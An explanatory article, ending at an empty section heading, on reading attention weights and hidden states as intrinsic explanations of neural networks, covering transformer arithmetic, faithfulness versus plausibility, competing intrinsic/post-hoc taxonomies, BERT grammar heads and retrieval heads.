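# Intrinsic explanation methods: reading attention weights and hidden layers of an unmodified neural network

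## What can be read inside a neural network

Intrinsic explanation methods explain what a neural network does by reading the numbers inside it, chiefly its attention weights, hidden states and weight matrices. They leave the architecture unmodified, adding no component to produce explanations. Post-hoc methods, by contrast, work from outside the model, using its inputs and outputs. Many authors define "intrinsic" differently, reserving it for models built from the start to be understandable.

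A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers by tables of learned parameters and applies some simple functions. Anyone who has the model can print every number in this calculation, but even a short phrase produces thousands of them, all without labels. The hard part is working out which of them, if any, explain why the network produced that output.

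### From a phrase to a prediction

Most of the argument concerns language models, and most language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. The variant that generates text repeatedly takes some text, such as "Data visualization empowers", and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. That example comes from *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which teaches beginners with a browser tool that runs GPT-2, a small language model.

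The model first splits the phrase into four tokens, which are words or parts of words: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Tokens don't always match the words a reader has in mind, so a score attached to "em" means little until someone puts "em" and "powers" back together. The model then looks up a vector for each token (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

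From here on, every position in the phrase has its own vector, and each layer of the network updates it. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. A layer consists of two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately: in the original design it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

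x′ = x + attention output
x″ = x′ + feed-forward output

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this running total as the "residual stream", from which every block reads and to which every block writes. The additions have a useful consequence. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, the final vector is simply the starting vector plus everything that every block added, which gives an analyst a natural way to divide up the credit for an output. (Only up to a point, since what a late block adds depends on what the early blocks did.)

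After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a learned matrix to get a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them. In an example from Cho and colleagues, "visualize" is the most likely of the five candidates, with a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a higher one, although nothing in the layers below has changed. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

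### The attention formula, worked by hand

Attention is the only step at which positions exchange information. For each position the model multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another together determine how much the first position takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

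Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions as rows, and dₖ is the length of a key. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. The division by √dₖ keeps these numbers in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance dₖ, so with keys of length 64 the typical score would be about 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Dividing by √64 = 8 undoes that.

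Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A text-generating model masks out later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, so the third token, "em", can attend only to "visualization", "Data" and itself. If the scaled scores were 2, 1 and 0 (numbers invented for easy arithmetic), the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and the attention weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

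The last step uses these weights to average the value vectors. Real ones have dozens of entries, but two will do here. Let the value vector be (1, 0) for "visualization", (0, 1) for "Data" and (1, 1) for "em". Then

0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33)

and this vector, after one more matrix multiplication, goes into the running total at "em".

When people read attention, they read weights like this 0.67, which is the share that the value vector for "visualization" received in one average. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes each weight as a direct indication of relative importance, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show that "visualization" mattered most. The shares must sum to 1, so the network has to distribute them even when no earlier token holds anything useful.

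### Heads, layers and mixing

Each layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so different heads can gather different information. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer and six layers in the half of the network that reads the input. That makes 48 separate tables of attention weights for one sentence, and anyone who wants to show "the attention" has to pick one or combine them.

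Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers, where hidden states already mix information from several tokens. In the first layer, attention at "em" averages value vectors that each come from a single token. By the second layer, the hidden state at "visualization" already contains information from "Data", so what "em" receives from that position is a blend. In a text-generating model, only the first token's hidden state remains unmixed, because no tokens come before it.

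Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much the hidden states in BERT blend information from different tokens. BERT is a 12-layer transformer in which every position can draw on the whole text. For 408 examples, about 21,700 tokens in all, they computed how sensitive each hidden state was to each input token and scaled each state's sensitivities to sum to 1. A token's median share of the hidden state at its own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share in 30% of cases.

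Hidden states in late layers can usually still be matched to their words. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer hidden states back to the input vectors, and the nearest match in the sentence was the right token 93% of the time. So a hidden state can remain recognizable as the one for "visualization" even when most of what shaped it came from elsewhere. (The shares of influence are measures of sensitivity, and another measure would give different figures, though probably not a different trend.) In a deep layer, an attention weight of 0.67 on the position of "visualization" is therefore a weight on a mixture of information from that word and others. Brunner and colleagues list about a dozen earlier works that overlooked this and treated the weights as links between words.

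### What changes with the input, and what does not

The word "weights" causes a good deal of confusion because it has two meanings. A weight matrix is a table of parameters that the model learns in training and then uses unchanged for every input. The model computes attention weights afresh for each text, and Brunner and colleagues explicitly say that these are not model parameters. It also computes hidden states afresh. When GPT-2 processes a different phrase, every query, key, value, attention weight and hidden state will generally change, while the matrices that produce them stay the same. Some authors add to the confusion by writing "hidden-layer weights" when they mean hidden states.

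*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a particular decision, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves as a whole. A local explanation might answer "Why did the model label this review negative?", and a global one might answer "What does the model generally do with negation?" Attention weights and hidden states are computed for each input, so they lend themselves to local explanations, while weight matrices lend themselves to global ones because they are the same for every input.

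The match is not strict. A researcher can collect attention weights over thousands of sentences and find, say, a head that usually links verbs to their direct objects, which is a global finding built from local readings. But that finding does not necessarily explain a particular output, because the head may have contributed nothing to it. Bibal and colleagues make a similar point, that studies finding grammatical structure in attention support global explanations but do not provide the local ones that are needed.

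### The recurrent network with one attention layer

Much of the early evidence comes from an older and simpler design. A recurrent network reads a text token by token and carries a hidden state forward from each step to the next. The usual choice was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network built to retain information over longer stretches, run once in each direction so that the hidden state at every word reflects the text on both sides. Researchers then put a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give the standard form:

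α = softmax(φ(h, Q))
h_α = Σ αₜ hₜ
ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

Here hₜ is the hidden state at word t, and φ scores each hidden state against a query Q, which might represent the question in a question-answering task. The network averages the hidden states, weighted by their attention weights α, and a final layer with parameters θ and output function σ turns the average into a prediction ŷ. The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example, except that the hidden states serve as the values.

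People understandably treat the weights in this design as explanations, since there is only one list, with one number per word, directly beneath the output. Jain and Wallace show a negative movie review in which the heat map highlights the word "waste", and they grant that it is tempting to hold that word responsible for the prediction. A long dispute over whether it is responsible began with a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), *Attention is not not Explanation*.

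A recurrent hidden state also mixes in information from neighboring words, so Jain and Wallace tested a variant in which each hidden state depends on only one word. Results from recurrent networks do not necessarily hold for transformers, which have many heads and layers, and Bibal and colleagues call for more research comparing the two. Some researchers still prefer the older recurrent design. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, a 2025 paper, uses it because preliminary tests on BERT-like models offered "little hope" of finding a single head or layer that gives explanations people find convincing.

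### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers repeatedly confused faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person.

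A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. Asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is valid, but the researchers did not find it in the pathways they traced through the model. They found two pathways running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum (near 92), and the other worked out only that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combined, these give 95.

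In the full study, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online research articles, Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to do sums by a separate route. Anthropic concedes that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the total computation, so its account of the pathways is incomplete. However, that limitation alone does not easily explain the mismatch.

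Jacovi and Goldberg worried that unfaithful explanations could do harm when the stakes are high. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than with no explanation. Inspecting the explanation will not reveal the problem, because anyone who knew the model's workings well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one.

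An explanation can help its users without accurately describing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

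Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. For instance, they might delete the words an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Such tests make it easy to find a counterexample to nearly any method, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep labeling methods "not faithful" on this basis. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose.

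Nobody has settled how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls validating it an open problem because conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. One of its objections is that some tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, whereas a single language model can produce different answers and explanations when given the same input twice.

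## What separates intrinsic from post-hoc explanation

The literature uses both "intrinsic" and "post hoc" for reading the attention weights of an unmodified model, because authors use the labels to answer two different questions. One is what the method reads, and the other is whether anyone built or trained the model with explanation in mind. Suppose a company trains a transformer to sort movie reviews without planning to explain it, and an auditor later prints its attention weights. The method looks intrinsic because the auditor is reading the model's own numbers, but it also fits the label "post hoc" (Latin for "after this") because the auditor arrived after training.

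### Definitions by what the method reads

*Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) surveys explanation methods that involve more than one kind of data, such as images and text. It defines an intrinsic method as one that analyzes the internal structure and parameters of the model that does the task, and a post-hoc method as one that works only from that model's output. A third class, the separate module, covers methods that build a new model to produce the explanation. Developers may train this module along with the task model (joint training) or build it once the task model is finished (incremental training).

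Most of the methods listed as intrinsic use attention. A typical one answers a question about a picture and uses a heat map to show which regions got the most weight.

Others make roughly the same distinction. In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) call an explanation intrinsic if it comes directly from the model's internal representation and post-hoc if it needs an external explainer. *LEMON* (2026) classes both attention weights and gradients as "model-intrinsic" and reserves "post-hoc" for methods that send the model inputs and examine its outputs.

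Rodis and colleagues do not always follow their own rule. They cite an emotion-recognition study by Asokan and colleagues as an example of intrinsic explanation, but list it as post-hoc in their summary table. Kumar and colleagues compared hidden states across layers and found that deep layers separate emotions better than shallow ones. Rodis and colleagues class this study as post-hoc too, although hidden states are plainly internal. The likely reason is that they elsewhere describe post-hoc methods as starting after the model has delivered its results, which would include studying the layers of a finished model.

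### Definitions by how the model was built

In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) call a network "intrinsic" if it is "specifically created to render an explanation along with its output". They say developers can do this by giving the network an attention mechanism, or by adding an explanation task and training on both tasks at once. A bird classifier by Hendricks and colleagues counts as intrinsic under this definition because it comes with a text generator that writes reasons for each classification. Rodis and colleagues place the same system in a different category, separate modules.

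*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language models, also reserves "intrinsic" for models that are interpretable by design. In the survey, post-hoc methods explain a model after training and can use any amount of information about it, from only running the model to accessing every weight and operation. A method that reads all the weights could not be post-hoc under the definition of Rodis and colleagues.

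Drawing the line by timing is useful in practice because, if a deployed model causes harm, investigators need a method that works on the model they have, whether or not its makers planned for an inquiry. Such a method also cannot make the model perform worse, since it doesn't change the model.

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) treat "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" as rival beliefs about which models can be explained. On their account, the intrinsic camp holds that only models designed for explanation can be explained, and the post-hoc camp holds that black-box models can be explained too, though with difficulty. The paper also describes newer approaches that fit neither camp, such as optimizing an otherwise ordinary model so that explanations of it become faithful.

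*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives what is probably the best argument for caring about design. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it does not ensure that the model will contain readable variables that its predictions depend on. A probe or a gradient may still explain such a model correctly, but this is not certain, and designing a model for explanation does not guarantee a correct explanation either. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar quote Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs verification, and cite the contradictory findings on attention as a case where verification has been hard.

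*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a causal test. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the model's computation, so that a change to them directly changes the output. Probes fail this test because the model's output is the same with or without them. Gao and colleagues also classify sparse autoencoders as post-hoc. These are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features that are easier to read.

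Attention weights and hidden states lie on the path from input to output in every transformer, including the auditor's, so the causal test alone does not exclude them. Only the requirement that an explanation be interpretable could exclude them, and whether these numbers are interpretable is in dispute. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts and then bases its answer on those concepts alone. Some versions add a side channel that carries other information around the concepts to preserve accuracy. Gao and colleagues still class these versions as intrinsic, although the explanation only partially corresponds to the computation.

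*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) defines the two terms relative to the prediction instead of the end of training. An intrinsic explanation forms during the prediction and the model relies on it, while a post-hoc explanation comes afterwards. Attention weights clearly form during the prediction, but it is disputed whether the model relies on them in the way a reader would assume.

### Two distinctions instead of one

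La Rosa's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), avoids much of this by using two pairs of terms. The first pair distinguishes self-explainable networks, which contain components that help explain their results, from post-hoc methods, which are for models that are not readily interpretable by design. The second distinguishes intrinsic methods, which draw on the model's inner workings, from extrinsic methods, which use external means, such as a simpler model fitted to imitate the original.

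La Rosa notes that many authors treat "self-explainable" and "intrinsic" as synonyms, and uses the reading of attention patterns in a transformer to show that they differ. This method uses only the model's own components, so it is intrinsic. But a transformer is not a self-explainable architecture, so the method is also post-hoc. La Rosa calls it a "post-hoc intrinsic method", which also describes the auditor's situation. The two labels are compatible because whether a method uses only the model's own components is a separate question from whether the model is self-explainable.

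### Objections to the whole split

In the workshop paper *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten existing classification schemes and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Søgaard keeps the distinction between local and global explanations but considers the one between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations "inherently problematic".

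One objection is that the boundary is hard to locate. Researchers normally train a probe after the model is finished, but Søgaard asks what happens if they train it during the model's last epoch (one pass through the training data). It is unclear whether that probe is intrinsic or post-hoc, and its training could also start one or two epochs earlier. A real example is TracIn, which runs after training but uses copies of the model saved during training to trace a prediction back to training examples.

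A distinction can still be useful when its boundary is fuzzy, and few researchers train probes this way. Søgaard's other objection seems more serious. "Post-hoc" means "after the model made this prediction" for a local explanation, but "after the model finished training" for a global one. The term therefore has two meanings in any scheme that crosses local and global with intrinsic and post-hoc.

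Søgaard also found six methods that more than one of the schemes had classified. The schemes classified four of them differently, but the differences were not all of the same kind. For LIME, which fits a small, simple model to a large model's outputs on altered inputs, the schemes differed on whether it is local or global.

Søgaard proposes replacing the split between intrinsic and post-hoc methods with two other distinctions. A method is backward if it sends anything back through the network, as gradient methods do, and forward otherwise. It is global if it fits its own parameters to a sample of data, and local otherwise. Reading attention weights is therefore forward and local, probing is forward and global, and computing a gradient is backward and local.

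Søgaard concludes from these definitions that local methods cannot be unfaithful, because they only read off quantities, and that the only possible error is to misinterpret those quantities. This idea of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. An attention weight of 0.67 is the exact number the model used, but an auditor reads it to infer why the model gave its answer, and a wrong inference matters just as much whether it is called unfaithfulness or misinterpretation.

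### Four combinations

The two questions are independent, so there are four combinations of answers.

| | Training had no explanation objective | Training had an explanation objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Method reads the model's internals** | Read a frozen model's attention weights, or train a probe on its hidden states | Add a loss on the attention weights and leave the architecture unchanged |
| **Method uses inputs and outputs** | Query the model with altered inputs | Train a separate explainer alongside the model |

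To see how they differ, take a review classifier of the older design, a recurrent network with one attention layer, and the review "The film is a waste". The classifier gives a probability of 0.95 that the review is negative. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The auditor can read a frozen classifier by running the review through it and printing the five attention weights: 0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.65, the last of which is for "waste". The auditor can also collect hidden states from a few thousand reviews and train a probe to predict from them whether each word is a noun. Neither method changes the classifier's parameters or predictions.

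Developers can add a loss on attention. Before training, they ask people to mark the words that justify each label. During training, the loss penalizes low weights on the marked words. If someone marks "waste", the trained network might give it a weight of 0.90. The auditor prints the weights exactly as before, and the network has the same layers and number of parameters. But the parameter values differ, so the network may classify some reviews differently.

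Now the auditor can only send reviews to the classifier and see its output. Blanking out "waste" lowers the probability of a negative review from 0.95 to 0.55, and blanking out "film" lowers it to 0.94. The auditor scores each word by the size of the drop, which is 0.40 for "waste" and 0.01 for "film". The same procedure would work on a classifier with no attention layer.

The developers build a separate explainer, a second network that takes the review and the classifier's probabilities and writes a sentence such as "The reviewer calls the film a waste." They train the two networks together, so a badly written reason leads to adjustments in both. The explainer adds a component to the original system, so the architecture is no longer unmodified.

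Existing separate modules fall into more than one of these cells. Rodis and colleagues describe an explainer by Barratt that is a separate network but reads the classifier's internals, because it takes the activations of the classifier's layers as input. Building an explainer incrementally leaves the task model unchanged, which puts the explainer in the left-hand column. Park and colleagues trained the same kind of explanation module jointly with the task model for answering questions about images, and incrementally for recognizing activities.

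### Where attention, probes and gradients end up

No standard defines the categories in this table or in any other. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that post-hoc explainability and inherent interpretability have no formal definitions, and both papers led by Madsen make similar complaints about the terminology. The terms also vary between papers. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses "passive" and "active", while *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) uses "post-hoc" and "ante-hoc". *GFGE* (2026) points out that a hybrid method can validly carry several labels. *Task and Explanation Network* (2024) lists the three stages of Rodis and colleagues, then presents a method it calls "quite different" from all of them.

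The terminology also varies in two other sources. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) divides methods into "joint" and "post-hoc". *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) reserves "intrinsic" for models with a simple, transparent structure.

| Source | Attention weights | Probes | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
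| Ras and colleagues | Intrinsic | – | Visualization |
| Madsen and colleagues, 2021 survey | Intrinsic | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Sun and colleagues | Joint | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| La Rosa | Intrinsic and post-hoc | – | Extrinsic |
| *LEMON* | Intrinsic | – | Intrinsic |
| *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* | Post-hoc | – | – |
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | – | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |

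Attention gets the widest range of labels. Sun and colleagues call it joint because the attention layer sits inside the main model and learns along with it. But an ordinary attention layer learns only from the task, so "joint" here does not imply an explanation objective. The 2024 paper by Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues specifically lists "old-school" attention, meaning the single layer on top of a recurrent network, as intrinsic. It is less natural to say that a transformer has attention for the sake of explanation, since it uses attention to move information between positions.

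Researchers also use the word "attention" inconsistently. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested five "attention based" methods, including LIME and several gradient-based methods, on the image classifier VGG-16. VGG-16 has no attention layer, so their "attention maps" are heat maps over the image, and their negative conclusion does not bear directly on attention weights.

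Probes are post-hoc under definitions based on design or timing. Definitions based on what a method reads are harder to apply, because a probe takes hidden states as input but is itself a separately trained, external model. Under the definition used by Akula, Wang and colleagues, a probe would be intrinsic by one half and post-hoc by the other. In the four-way table, it belongs with the methods that read internals, because it cannot work without hidden states.

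Gradients are the closest call. To compute how sensitive an output is to each part of the input, software has to work back through every layer, which is why *LEMON* calls gradients intrinsic. But the result describes only the relation between input and output. If two networks computed exactly the same function with different internals, their attention weights could differ while their input gradients would be identical. One could even estimate such a gradient from outside, by nudging the input slightly and watching the output. That is a good reason to group input gradients with methods that use inputs and outputs. (It does not cover every use of gradients. When Brunner and colleagues measured how sensitive BERT's hidden states were to each token, the thing they were explaining was internal.)

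### What "unmodified" leaves open

Much of the remaining confusion comes from calling a model "unmodified" without specifying what was left unchanged. *T-MoXAI* (2026) describes post-hoc methods as explaining trained models without modifying their architecture. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* sets a stricter condition: the method must not interfere with the model's design or its training. Adding a loss on attention weights fails this stricter condition because it changes the training, even though it leaves the design alone.

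A penalty on the attention weights also interferes with the model a good deal. In the review classifier, the attention weights depend on the scoring function and the hidden states, and the hidden states depend on the recurrent network's matrices and the word vectors. The penalty can therefore directly affect all of these parameters during training. It affects the final layer only indirectly, because that layer comes after attention and adjusts to the different averages it receives. One extra term in the loss can thus change every parameter in the model without adding or removing any. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly notes that in models with a built-in explanation generator, joint training lets the generator influence the predictor, which sometimes benefits the task.

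Developers can choose where such training directs a network's attention. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) trained networks to locate crack tips while steering them toward target attention maps. Some targets followed the physical stress field around the crack, while others deliberately steered attention toward regions that the researchers expected to be less informative. The study trained ten randomly initialized networks for each target and tracked segmentation quality separately from agreement with the target map. The best single network had a stress-field target, which suggests that a sensible target can help with the task. However, a map trained toward a target is weaker evidence of what the network would have relied on otherwise.

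In computer vision, "probe" can mean a final classification layer that researchers train on top of a frozen network. *How to Probe* (2025) reports that explanations depend heavily on the weights of that layer, both for post-hoc methods and for inherently interpretable models. Two teams could therefore use the same frozen network and get different heat maps because they trained the last layer differently.

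A probe that only inspects hidden states adds a new component next to the model without changing how the model computes its answers. An auditor can confirm this by checking that the model's parameters are the same before and after the probe is added. But the auditor needs the training records to find out whether the developers penalized the attention weights during training, because the architecture looks the same either way.

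## The case for reading attention weights

People who read attention weights as explanations point out that the model itself uses these numbers to compute its answer. The weights are available after a single run with no extra computation, whereas a post-hoc method has to alter the input and compare outputs, often many times, to work out what mattered. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, call attention "naturally interpretable" because each weight is the share that one word gets when the model computes the next representation of another. On this view, a word with a weight of 0.67 supplied most of the information the model used at that step.

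This is a claim about where information came from, not a full account of why the model gave its answer. It looked especially convincing in machine translation, the task for which researchers first developed attention.

### Word alignments in translation

Early neural translation systems had an encoder, which compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder, which generated the translation from that vector. Quality dropped sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for every source word and had the decoder compute a new weighted average of them for each word it generated. The computation is the same as in a recurrent classifier with one attention layer, except that the decoder's current hidden state is the query, so each word of the translation gets its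 own list of weights. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

A heat map shows the weights as a grid, with the English words along the top and the French words down the side. Bahdanau and colleagues shaded each cell from black for 0 to white for 1. The weights in each row sum to 1, so a reader can pick a French word and look along its row for the bright cells.

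Most of the bright cells lie on the diagonal, because English and French usually put words in a similar order. One exception is the translation of "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". The row for "zone" is bright at "Area", two words past the diagonal, and the next two rows are bright at "Economic" and then "European". In another sentence, "the man" became "l'homme", and the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man". The weight on "man" makes sense because the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun.

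This evidence is good but limited. Bahdanau and colleagues showed alignments for four sentences, three of them chosen at random, and judged them by eye. Still, translation suits the method unusually well, because the decoder gets nearly all its information about the source sentence through these weighted averages, and anyone who reads both languages can check whether the alignments are sensible.

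### Regions of an image

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to captioning photographs in *Show, Attend and Tell*. An image network divides the photo into a 14 × 14 grid and computes a vector for each of the 196 regions. As the caption generator writes each word, it assigns a weight to every region. The weights for each word form a heat map, so a reader can see which part of the photo had the most weight when the model wrote "frisbee".

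The published maps look smoother than the attention weights they are drawn from. Xu and colleagues enlarged each grid of weights by a factor of 16 to cover the 224 × 224 image, then blurred it. They also note that neighboring grid cells draw on heavily overlapping areas of the photo. A highlight that seems to follow a dog's outline comes from a few coarse weights, so its edges mean little.

In the version of the model that averages over regions, the maps are partly a by-product of captioning and partly the result of a penalty that Xu and colleagues added. The penalty pushed the weights on each region to total about 1 over the whole caption, so that no part of the photo went unused. It improved the captions, as they intended, but it also produced some of the spread in the maps.

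Heat maps seem most useful when the model is wrong. One incorrect caption reads "A woman holding a clock in her hand." If the map for "clock" is bright over the object in her hand, the model probably misidentified it. If the map is bright somewhere else, the word may have come from the background.

Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, counted errors of this kind. Their model answers questions about images in two rounds of attention. In the first round, it uses the question as a query over 196 image regions and adds the weighted average of the regions to the question vector. It uses the sum as the query for the second round. For "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the first attention map covers the bicycle, the basket and the dogs, and the second narrows to the dogs, which are the answer.

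They then took 100 questions that the model had got wrong. In 22 cases the attention was on the wrong region, and in 42 it was on the right one. The other 36 were ambiguous questions or had bad labels. So in about two-thirds of the genuine mistakes, the map showed a sensible location but didn't explain the error. That is still useful to a developer, who learns that the model's trouble is in recognizing things rather than finding them.

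### Heads that track grammar

BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it produces 144 grids of weights for one sentence. Choosing among them is much easier if particular heads do the same recognizable job on every sentence.

Clark and colleagues tested this on newspaper text that linguists had annotated with grammatical relations. In these annotations each word links to the word it depends on, so "the" links to its noun and a direct object links to its verb. The scoring takes three steps:

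1. Convert weights between tokens to weights between words. If BERT has split a word, add up the weights that its pieces receive and average the weights that they give.
2. For each word, treat whichever other word gets the most weight as the head's guess.
3. Count how often the guess matches the annotation, separately for each relation and in both directions.

This method requires no training, so no extra model helps the head. But some relations are easy to guess from position alone. For example, the word after "the" is often its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left. The head labeled 8-10 is the tenth head in layer 8.

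| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy | Best positional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive to its noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifier to its noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
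| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The best head for noun modifiers scores 70.4%, only 0.2 points above a positional rule, but for direct objects the gap is almost 47 points. Picking the best of 144 heads inflates the result a little, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. No single head does well on grammar as a whole.

Head 5-4 also links mentions of the same person or thing, such as "she" and an earlier name. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention, 52% for matching the main word, and 69% for a hand-written system of rules.

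To measure how much grammar the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144 heads, together with standard word vectors. It correctly linked 77% of words to the words they depend on grammatically. A small network given the word vectors and the distances between words, but not BERT's attention weights, scored 58%. When they replaced most of BERT's learned parameters with random ones, the probe's accuracy fell to 30%, so the grammar comes from BERT's training rather than from the probe.

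The same study found that much of BERT's attention means very little. BERT's input contains a separator token after each passage of text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues suspect that attention to the separator serves as a "no-op" when a head's function doesn't apply. In head 8-10, for instance, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Gradients are consistent with this idea, because from layer 5 on, changing the weight on the separator barely changes BERT's output. A reader may therefore need to ignore the largest weight in a row.

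### Retrieval heads

An attention head can match a grammatical relation even if the model works just as well without it. Later work on large language models went further by finding heads that perform a specific function and then switching them off.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information out of long texts. They used the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one sentence in a long, unrelated document and asks a question that only this sentence answers. As the model writes each token of its answer, a head counts as copying that token if the position with its largest weight lies inside the needle and holds the same token. The head's retrieval score is

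|g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set that the head copied. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if it averaged more than 0.1.

In every model tested, from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. Further training mostly left the same heads in place. Scores in a base model and its chat or long-context version correlated above 0.8, while scores in models from different families correlated below 0.1.

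Newer work finds a similar pattern. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found that between 4% and 9% of heads were retrieval heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that in two larger Qwen3 models the strong retrieval heads are few, occur mostly in later layers, and score consistently across documents. The percentage depends partly on model design. According to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), models with fewer, wider heads have a higher proportion of retrieval heads but a similar number of them.

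Heads that share this name may work differently in different models. *HeadMem* (2026) examined what such heads attend to when a word in a question also occurs earlier in the text. In Llama and Mistral models they mostly attend to the token after the earlier occurrence, while in Qwen2.5 they attend to the earlier occurrence itself.

### Switching heads off

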